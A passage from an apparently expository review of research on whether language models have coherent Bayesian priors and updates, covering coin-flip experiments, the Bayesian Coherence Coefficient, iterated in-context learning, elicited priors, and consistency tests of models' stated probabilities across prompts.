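Two projects apply the idea to language models. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces the usual positional encoding and causal mask with versions that keep the order of words inside each item but not the order of the items, so the output is provably the same for every arrangement. *PEARL* (2025) keeps the architecture and changes the fine-tuning. A small second network searches for the arrangement of examples on which the language model performs worst, and the language model trains on that arrangement. These methods can make a model more reliable when order is arbitrary, but they impose the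 symmetry through architecture or fine-tuning, so passing a shuffling test afterwards is no evidence of what pretraining produces.

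## What prior do models start from, and do they update it by Bayes' rule?

The martingale test and the shuffling tests check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with any prior. They do not identify the prior or measure whether each piece of evidence moves the forecast by the right amount. When a single forecast is wrong, it is often impossible to tell from that forecast whether the model started from a bad prior or updated a good one badly.

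On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule is an addition. If A and B are rival hypotheses, then

log-odds of A after the evidence = log-odds of A before it + log [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. A tail is four times as likely with the 0.2 coin, so each tail lowers the base-2 log-odds of the 0.8 coin by 2. The table shows the probability that each of three forecasters gives to the 0.8 coin, with the log-odds in brackets.

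| Tails seen | Even prior, correct updates | Prior of 0.9, correct updates | Even prior, half-size updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 (0) | 0.900 (3.17) | 0.500 (0) |
| 3 | 0.015 (−6) | 0.123 (−2.83) | 0.111 (−3) |
| 6 | 0.0002 (−12) | 0.002 (−8.83) | 0.015 (−6) |

The forecaster with the lopsided prior and the one with half-size updates nearly agree after three tails but differ widely after six. The lopsided prior causes a constant error of 3.17 in the log-odds, while the error from half-size updates grows with every toss. Telling the two errors apart therefore requires measuring both the prior and the updates.

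### Biased coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the priors of small open models and tested whether the models update them by Bayes' rule. The models included Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE 7B, in base and instruction-tuned versions. To find each model's prior, they gave it 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails".

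Every model favoured heads, some of them strongly. The probability a model assigns to heads is the mean of its implied prior over the coin's bias, but it doesn't determine the prior's spread. Some of the models' vocabularies have a single token for "heads" but split "tails" in two, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that "tails" is the rarer word in training text. If so, a base model that favours heads may predict text about coins quite well, even though it describes coins themselves badly.

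They then added a sentence stating the bias, of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." The base models mostly ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, regardless of X. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when X was 0 or 100. Size made little difference among the Pythia models, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. This looks more like a failure to update than a result about priors, though Gupta and colleagues discuss it under that heading. A Bayesian who believed the sentence would give heads a probability of X%, whatever their prior.

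Listing earlier tosses in the prompt worked better than stating the coin's bias. As few as three tosses brought the forecasts of both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the true bias. Some gap remained even after 100 tosses, though, and the largest Pythia model was often worse than the smaller ones at using the tosses.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that deviations from Bayesian forecasts come mainly from bad priors and not from faulty updates. Their evidence is a sequence of 100 tosses in which the coin's bias is 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. They compared each model's forecasts along the sequence with a Bayesian rule that counts heads and tails, and with a modified rule that multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller γ, old tosses gradually lose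 their weight, and the total weight of all past tosses never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The best-fitting values were below 1 for every model:

| Model | Base: γ (tosses remembered) | Instruction-tuned: γ (tosses remembered) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 (1.5) | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0) | 0.31 (1.4) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2) | 0.91 (11.2) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4) | 0.47 (1.9) |

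The forecasts broadly followed Bayes' rule, and with the discount the fit was sometimes almost perfect. But the discount is itself an error in updating, at least for a coin with a fixed bias. With γ = 0.5, close to the value for the Gemma base model, and a starting count of one head and one tail, the forecast of heads is 0.375 after a head then a tail, but 0.625 after a tail then a head. Bayes' rule would give the same forecast in both cases, whatever the prior over biases.

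Some discounting of older tosses could be reasonable, since the coin in this experiment did change. A Bayesian who thought the bias might shift would also give more weight to recent tosses. But the coin changed only once in 100 tosses, and a memory of two or three tosses suits a coin that changes almost constantly.

If the same discount applies to a fixed coin, it also helps explain why 100 tosses were not enough. For a coin with a bias of 0.2 and γ = 0.88, the forecast keeps varying around the right value with a standard deviation of about 0.10, however long the prompt is. A bad prior has a smaller effect after 100 tosses. One equivalent to ten extra tosses, seven of them heads, would move the forecast only from 0.20 to about 0.25. The models do start from a prior tilted towards heads, but the claim that their updates are sound is stronger than the fitted discounts support.

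Falck and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning makes models less Bayesian. The discounts suggest this for Gemma and Llama, but the opposite for Mistral.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A coin experiment needs a reference Bayesian model, and the experimenter supplies its likelihood. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the likelihoods from the language model itself, so they could test updating on ordinary sentences. In one of their prompts, the speaker remarks on literary styles and then names a favourite author. The competing hypotheses are completions such as "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare", and the evidence is another sentence, such as one saying that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

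For each pair of completions c₁ and c₂ and each piece of evidence x, they computed two numbers:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Suppose a model at first gives Austen half the probability of Shakespeare, and the sentence about social observers raises that ratio to 0.75. The observed update is the natural log of 1.5, or 0.41. If the model gives the words "social observers" three times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare, the expected update is log 3, or 1.10. The observed update has the right sign but is only 37% of the expected size. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over a whole dataset.

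The two updates can differ even though every language model is coherent over strings. The likelihood comes from a text in which the author precedes the evidence, and the posterior comes from a text in which the evidence precedes the author. The updates match only if the odds between Austen and Shakespeare are the same in both orders. This requirement resembles Fortini and Petrone's second condition for exchangeability, and even a good model of text could violate it, since people do not order their remarks at random.

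Imran and colleagues generated the dataset with GPT-4o. It covers ten categories and gives 6,460 combinations of completions, evidence and opening remarks. They tested only base models on it. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope comes from a straight line fitted to the observed updates against the expected ones, and would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. The last column gives the share of updates in the expected direction.

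| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

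Across all the models, the coefficient rose with size (its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91) and with scores on four of six common benchmarks. For Pythia models saved at different points in training, it tended to rise as training went on, but not significantly. Imran and colleagues did not compute it for untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of it comes from pretraining.

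A model can have a high coefficient and still make updates of the wrong size, because multiplying every observed update by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. The forecaster with half-size updates in the first table would have a coefficient of 1. The models' slopes are all below 0.5, which suggests that they update far too little. Llama 3.1 8B has a slope of 0.46, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by only about 8.

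Part of this shortfall may come from the likelihoods. The probability of a long sentence depends on many details of wording, and the resulting random variation in the expected updates flattens the fitted line even if the models' updates are the right size on average. Consistent with this, the slopes were lower for less probable evidence. A standard correction divides the slope by the square of the correlation, which assumes that all the scatter comes from the expected updates. The corrected slope is 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the largest model in each family. The larger base models therefore seem to update too little even under the assumption most favorable to them, though perhaps not by much.

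Imran and colleagues considered measuring the squared difference between expected and observed updates instead of their correlation, which would have penalised updates of the wrong size. They rejected this measure because a model that gives every token the same probability would have an error of zero. But that model is coherent, so zero is the correct score. The correlation depends on how much a model learns from the evidence as well as on its coherence, so the improvement with model size could come from either.

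### Updating during a game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used the same coefficient to track updating over many steps. The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, along with gpt-oss 20B, which is also post-trained. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B in every round. The prompt describes two possible types of opponent and gives the probability that each plays A, for example 0.28 and 0.63.

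This makes the correct update easy to calculate. Each time the opponent plays A, the log-odds of the first type should change by log(0.28/0.63), or −0.81 in natural logarithms, whether in round 1 or round 15.

Sobotka and colleagues measured both the model's stated belief and its internal belief about its opponent's type. For the stated belief, they asked the model which type it faced and recorded the probability of each possible answer. For the internal belief, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the opponent's true type from the model's activations just before it chose an action.

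In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. Llama's slope started near 1, so its updates were about the right size. Both kinds of belief then became less coherent. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and Llama's slope dropped below 1. In a poker game and in The Chameleon, a word game with a hidden impostor, the same fall took only three turns. In those two games, the expected updates came from the language model's own probabilities for what a player would do with each card or role.

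Sobotka and colleagues describe the later updates as under-reaction to new evidence. Forgetting could have a similar effect. If a model discounts older evidence, as the models in the coin experiment seemed to do, it loses part of its earlier updates each round, which would make its net updates too small. The coefficient alone does not distinguish under-reaction from forgetting.

The probe also extracts the most accurate information about the opponent that a linear classifier can find, and the model may not use that information when it acts. In about 95% of games, the best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on base versions of Qwen3, and the internal beliefs were again mostly more accurate than the stated ones. They did not measure the coefficient in those experiments, so the decline in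 coherence is a finding about post-trained models only.

### Recovering a prior from a chain of questions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, borrowed a method psychologists use to study people's priors. To find a model's prior over men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked about a man of that age, then repeated the process with each new answer. Here the researchers drew the ages, whereas in predictive Monte Carlo the model generates the data as well.

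If the model answers by drawing a hypothesis h from its posterior P(h | d), its answers eventually become draws from its prior. Suppose the current answer h is already a draw from the prior P(h). The experimenter draws data d from P(d | h), so the pair has the joint distribution P(h) · P(d | h). Replacing h with a new draw from P(h | d) leaves this joint distribution unchanged, so the new answer is also a draw from the prior. Under mild conditions, the distribution of answers converges to the prior from any starting point.

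A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Let a coin have a bias of 0.8 with prior probability 0.7, or a bias of 0.2 with prior probability 0.3, and let each question report one toss. After a head, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.903, and after a tail it is 0.368. If the chain starts from the 0.2 coin, the probability that the next answer is 0.8 is

0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475

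In the following rounds it is 0.628, 0.677 and 0.693, and it settles at 0.7, the prior probability.

Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to GPT-4, a post-trained model, with 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. For lifespans and five other everyday quantities, such as the running times of films and the baking times of cakes, the most common answers matched those psychologists had obtained from people. The main difference was that people overestimate the reigns of pharaohs, which GPT-4 estimated more accurately. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

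Zhu and Griffiths checked the recovered prior more directly in a task about genes and proteins. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene when a protein was absent, and how many of another 16 did when it was present. It then judged the strength of the protein and of the background causes. Zhu and Griffiths used the prior from these chains to predict GPT-4's judgements about samples of other sizes. This prior did slightly better than a uniform one in three of four comparisons. For proteins that activate the gene, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with the uniform prior. For proteins that suppress it, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26, respectively. GPT-4's answers correlated fairly well with the Bayesian predictions under both priors, so this is only weak evidence that the chains had found the right one.

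The experimenters also used the method for events on which GPT-4 tended to avoid direct predictions. Each question included a date for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI. They drew this date uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's previous answer. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

This step is harder to justify here than for lifespans. It is natural to assume that one meets a man at a random point in his life, but a model might place human-level AI just a few years before superhuman AI. The chain converges to the model's prior only if the experimenter draws the data from the same likelihood that the model uses. Otherwise the dates partly reflect how the experimenter chose to draw the data.

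### Chains that do not reveal a prior

In the coin experiment, the experimenters told GPT-4 the results of 10 tosses and asked how many heads to expect in 100. They then used its answer as the bias for the next 10 tosses. GPT-4's answers moved towards the extremes until most were close to 0 or 100. Taken at face value, this strange result means GPT-4's prior is that most coins land on the same side nearly every time. Zhu and Griffiths note that people produce a similar pattern in such experiments.

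Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, explain the pattern without a prior. Suppose the model simply scales up what it sees, answering 30 out of 100 after 3 heads in 10 tosses and 70 after 7. The next 10 tosses will usually contain slightly more or fewer heads, so the answer changes too. This random drift ends only when all 10 tosses come out the same, because every later answer is then the same 0 or 100. The average of θ(1 − θ), where θ is the bias used for the tosses, shrinks by a tenth in each round. After 12 rounds it is about 28% of its initial value, and most chains are near 0 or 100.

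This answering rule doesn't sample from a posterior, so the final distribution reflects the procedure. It also depends on the starting value. A chain that begins with 3 heads in 10 tosses ends at all heads with probability 0.3, and one that begins with 7 heads does so with probability 0.7. A Bayesian sampler's final distribution doesn't depend on the starting value, so Cui and Yu propose varying that value to see whether the final distribution changes.

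Six post-trained models were tested this way. GPT-4o mini's final distribution depended on the starting value almost exactly as the scaling-up rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct each reached the same distribution from every starting value, and none of these distributions was U-shaped. The two Claude models' answers clustered around 50 heads in 100, and Llama's were mostly low.

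GPT-4o's chains always ended near all heads, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could stop only at the other end. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B avoided predicting all heads, and its chains ended near all tails. For life expectancy, all six models reached similar distributions from every starting point. GPT-4 was not among the six, so the source of its U-shaped distribution remains uncertain.

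Independence from the starting value is necessary but not sufficient to show that a chain is sampling from a prior. For example, suppose a Bayesian forecaster has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and always reports the posterior mean, which is (h + 1)/12 after h heads in 10 tosses. The forecaster updates perfectly and the starting value stops mattering, but the chain settles on a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the uniform prior. The distribution is too narrow because the method needs a random draw from the posterior and the forecaster reports a best guess instead. A language model asked for a single number may well do the same, and the usual sampling setting does not prevent this if the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. The agreement on life expectancy is therefore weaker evidence for a recovered prior than it appears. Neither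 study tested a base model.

### Does a model use the prior it states?

A simpler approach is to ask the model for its prior. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) did this in *AutoElicit* for medical prediction problems, such as diagnosing heart disease from a patient's measurements. For each measurement, they asked a language model for the mean and standard deviation of its coefficient in a linear model, using 100 wordings of the task, and combined the answers into one distribution. In a study of people with dementia, a statistical model that predicted urinary tract infections reached a given accuracy more than six months earlier with these priors than with an uninformative prior.

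A useful stated prior may still differ from the one the language model uses when it makes predictions. To find the prior used in prediction, Capstick and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a post-trained model, to behave like a linear model and predict outcomes for 25 invented patients, without giving it any examples. They then fitted a linear model to the predictions and recorded its coefficients. They did this five times for each of the 100 wordings and took the resulting distribution over coefficients as the prior that GPT-3.5-turbo used in context.

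The prior that GPT-3.5-turbo used in context differed from its stated prior on all five medical datasets. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary infections. The in-context priors were often centred near zero, so the model's predictions used little of the medical knowledge in its stated priors. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has this knowledge but fails to apply it when it predicts.

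Capstick and colleagues then tested the updating separately from the prior. They put 25 real examples in the prompt, fitted coefficients to the new predictions in the same way, and compared the resulting posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the recovered in-context prior. Because this comparison starts from the model's own prior, a poor prior does not count against the update. The two posteriors agreed for diabetes and disagreed for heart disease. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, the comparison was unreliable because the model's predictions no longer resembled a linear model's once the prompt contained examples. They did not put the infection data, which were private, in a prompt.

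GPT-3.5-turbo updated correctly in one of two usable cases, which are too few to estimate how often it does so. The difference between the stated and the used prior is better supported, because it appeared on every dataset. So asking a model for its prior, at least in this form, is not a reliable way to find the prior behind its predictions.

### Fitted Bayesian curves

A Bayesian formula can also describe a model's behaviour very closely. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives the best example. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model, and questions about whether it would say a certain statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted some persona, such as a narcissist's. The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which pushed it towards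 the persona or away from it. They described the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona as

b + a·m + k·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and m the strength of the steering. In their interpretation, b is the log-odds of the persona under the model's prior, steering changes the prior, and the examples supply the evidence.

With a, b, k and α fitted to each persona, the formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona's answers became more likely than not. The effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale, as a change of prior and new evidence would for a Bayesian. The data could have contradicted this, for instance if steering had worked only in short prompts.

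The fit does not show that the model updates by the right amount, because k is fitted to the data. If every update were half the correct size, the best value of k would be half as large and the curve would fit just as well. The fit does not identify the prior either, because the offset b is also fitted and nobody measured the prior independently. The formula also assumes the likelihood. Imran and colleagues, by contrast, took the likelihoods from the model's own probabilities and fitted no parameters, so their test could detect updates of the wrong size.

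The exponent α is also a difficulty. If each example is independent evidence of the same strength, the log-odds should grow in proportion to N, which requires α = 0. Under the formula, later examples count for less, so with α = 0.5 the hundredth example would add only 5% as much as the first. Some discount could be justified if the examples partly repeat one another, but the researchers chose this form because earlier experiments had found such a pattern in models' predictions. They did not derive it from the content of the examples.

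The formula also fits averages better than individual responses. If the model switched abruptly from one answer to the other on each prompt, but after a different number of examples each time, the average over many prompts could still rise in a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve would look like gradual Bayesian learning even though no single response followed Bayes' rule.

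## Are a model's stated probabilities consistent across prompts?

A model might give a 0.7 probability of rain tomorrow and then, in a new conversation, a 0.5 probability of no rain tomorrow. The chain rule allows this because the two questions are different strings, but a prior over propositions would require the two probabilities to sum to 1. Almost all tests of consistency across separate prompts have used post-trained models, so they don't directly measure what pretraining produces.

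### Probability identities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran an early test in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 that take instructions through a system message, a feature of post-trained chat models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other.

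They then combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero under the rules of probability, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first expression averaged close to zero. The second, which adds two terms and subtracts only one, tended to be positive. Expressions with two more added terms than subtracted ones were even further from zero. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones from the same family, but no model was fully coherent.

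People make the same errors, and Zhu and Griffiths borrow an explanation from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a coherent probability θ underlies every answer, but that the forecaster can consult it only by drawing N yes-or-no samples. The forecaster then combines the samples with a prior that favours middling values, so the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. This moves every answer towards 1/2. With N = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.7 for either become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The second expression is then 0.10 instead of zero.

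The same rule passes the simplest consistency check, which is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. It turns underlying probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up to one. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent about negations and still be incoherent elsewhere.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times and found that the answers varied most when their average was near 1/2, as sampling would predict. This is weak support, since answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary. They acknowledge that a forecaster who always answers 0.5 would produce the same pattern of deviations, and that their results do not rule out a rival theory in which random errors corrupt the samples. The results therefore do not establish why the answers lean towards the middle. Even if the sampling explanation is correct, it uses the same prior for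 every event, and that prior contains none of the knowledge about particular events that pretraining might supply.

### Forecasts as betting odds

Bets offer another way to detect incoherence. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. Someone who used these probabilities as prices would pay 1.10 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so the buyer loses 0.10 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this idea to define an arbitrage metric, which can score many kinds of logical inconsistency on one scale before the outcomes are known.

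Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used Dutch books to compare separate chats with a single dialogue. They took forecasting questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and added logically related ones. The answers had to satisfy three rules: equivalent questions get the same probability, the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to one, and an event is never more probable than something it implies. They tested each rule with ten scenarios, using three post-trained models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B.

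For almost every combination of model and rule, the probabilities stated in separate chats broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that persists between conversations.

The single-dialogue result is weak evidence for a prior, because a model that has its first answer in context can make later answers fit it, even if the first was arbitrary. The result from separate chats is more relevant but hard to interpret. In principle, even a tiny inconsistency allows a Dutch book, so small random differences between answers could produce a high rate of violations.

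### The law of total probability

*Latent Coherence*, an October 2026 study by Peter Potash, tests whether models' stated probabilities obey the law of total probability. It measures the size of the inconsistencies and tries to separate random variation from real disagreement. Each test item gives a model some records and asks about an event that depends on a hidden factor. In one item, several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and its track record provides evidence of which it is. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability that the plant would close, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of closure if a reliable check showed that source to be careful. He also asked the corresponding questions for a careless source.

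Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 if it is careful and 0.3 if it is careless. These answers imply

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

If the model's direct answer is 0.70, its log-odds are 0.85 instead of 0.41, a difference (called the residual) of 0.44.

The items came from four families:

- reports from sources of unknown reliability
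- inspection logs for a machine with one of three possible faults
- claims made up of several statements, adapted from a fact-checking dataset called HoVer, with invented names so that models could not answer from memory
- tables of counts, with questions about what would happen if someone imposed a treatment

The first three families had one version that stated every probability and another that used only words such as "usually". Every item had an exact correct answer, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy separately. He gave the same 1,590 prompts to seven post-trained models, all of which reasoned before answering. In the table, the average gap is the average size of the residual, ignoring its sign, and the noise and persistent columns are in log-odds too.

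| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
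| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The gaps depended heavily on the type of item. On source and machine-fault items that included every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The largest gaps were on HoVer claims described only in words, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Every model's probabilities for the states of a hidden factor typically summed to within 0.02 of one, so the gaps came from combining them with the other probabilities.

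### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

The last two columns of the table come from items that Potash asked in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If an item's three residuals are 0.44, −0.40 and −0.04, they average to zero and the model's answers are only unstable, whereas residuals of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.48 mean that its judgments disagree under every wording. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that amount before estimating the disagreement that persists across wordings.

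GLM and Gemini have the same average gap and nearly the same noise, but only Gemini shows clear persistent incoherence, so averaging repeated answers should help GLM more than Gemini. DeepSeek has the second-lowest noise and a median gap of only 0.013. It is almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently incoherent on a few.

Noise is larger than persistent incoherence for every model in the table. Some of the noise probably doesn't come from changes in wording, because Potash tried each wording only once, and a model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. The estimates of persistent incoherence are based on 83 comparisons, so their intervals are wide.

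Persistent incoherence mostly varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would make either model coherent. On average, Haiku's direct answers were slightly higher than the implied ones, and Gemini's were slightly lower.

Incoherent answers were also less accurate. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with a residual above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as answers with a residual of 0.1 or less. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both answers can be wrong by the same amount. The implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model.

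### One belief behind sixteen answers

A less demanding approach is to ask whether a model's answers to different questions have a common cause. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, relying on the models' ability to follow instructions. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

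Each case came with 16 questions, each in its own prompt. Three asked how probable the event was, as a number, as a range, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of these decision questions came in equivalent sets. For example, a model should act the same way if it is told to screen patients with at least a 33.3% chance of disease, if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet on the disease wins 2 points when right and loses 1 when wrong.

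Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

with β positive and separate values of α and β for each question. They then inferred z from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would achieve 50%, and explained about 60–90% of the variation. Less capable models were much harder to predict. A second hidden number per case did not improve the predictions.

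These results do not show that the answers obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives the disease a probability of z in one prompt and gives its absence a probability of 1.2 − z in another. Then z predicts both answers perfectly, but they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Smolin and Wilder asked about only one event per case, with no negations or conditional probabilities, so their questions could not reveal this kind of error. The fitted α also allows for a model that accepts a bet only when z is above 60%, even if the stated odds make the bet worthwhile above 33%. Weaker models did show such inconsistencies, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form.

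A stricter version of the test used the threshold stated in each question and the same α and β for every question. When it was fitted on two types of decision, or on two domains, it still predicted the strongest models' answers well on the third. This is better evidence that these models apply something like one probability across different decisions. But some of the predictability comes from the cases themselves. If a model's answers all depend on the patient's age, they will rise and fall together across patients whether or not a belief connects them.

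Smolin and Wilder partly tested this by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several passages of reasoning about each case, then asking for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in answers about the same case came from differences between the passages. Answers given after the same passage also predicted one another better than answers given after different passages. Much of the belief that the method recovers therefore forms while the model is writing, so it cannot simply be a prior left by pretraining.

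### Do choices match stated beliefs?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's choices contain information missing from its stated probabilities. It uses four medical tasks, including diabetes and structural heart disease. A model stated the probability that a patient had the condition in one prompt, and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred in another. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are post-trained, and Llama 4 Scout presumably was too, since it had to follow the same instructions.

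Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of disease for two groups of patients but diagnoses the disease only in the first group, where it turns out to be more common. The model's choices then contain information that its stated probability leaves out. If the stated probability were the belief behind those choices, the choices would not help predict who has the disease once the stated probability was known.

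Adding the choice detectably improved predictions in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often only slightly. It reduced squared error by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. A second test checked whether choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and only one, Llama on childhood fever, clearly failed.

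A model can fail the first test because of random error in its stated probability, although Yamin and colleagues describe such a model as knowing more than it says. A choice made in a separate prompt is a second noisy measurement of the same underlying belief, and two noisy measurements predict better than one. The test can therefore show that the stated probability is an imperfect summary of the model's belief, but not that the choices rest on a different belief.

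They also ran a version of the total probability test on the same tasks. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical baseline, and doing well on the decision tests did not necessarily mean doing well on this one. A model can therefore make choices that closely follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities contradict one another.

### Noisy reports or no single belief?

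If a model had one belief about each proposition and reported it with random errors, averaging over repeats and wordings would remove the incoherence. Potash's results match this prediction for Claude Opus 5.5 and come close for GPT-6.1 Sol. They don't match it for Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku, so random error can't fully explain those models' incoherence.

A model's stated probabilities might also contain systematic errors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, the observed behaviour. It describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Common probabilities such as 0.7 may likewise be easier for a model to produce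 than 0.68, whatever it has computed internally.

The clearest evidence of distorted reporting comes from Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*. They tested Qwen3.8 27B, a post-trained model, with its reasoning switched off. For each of 160 items with three possible labels, they asked whether a given label applied and whether it did not. They measured both the probability of "yes" as the first word of the reply and the probability the model stated when asked for one.

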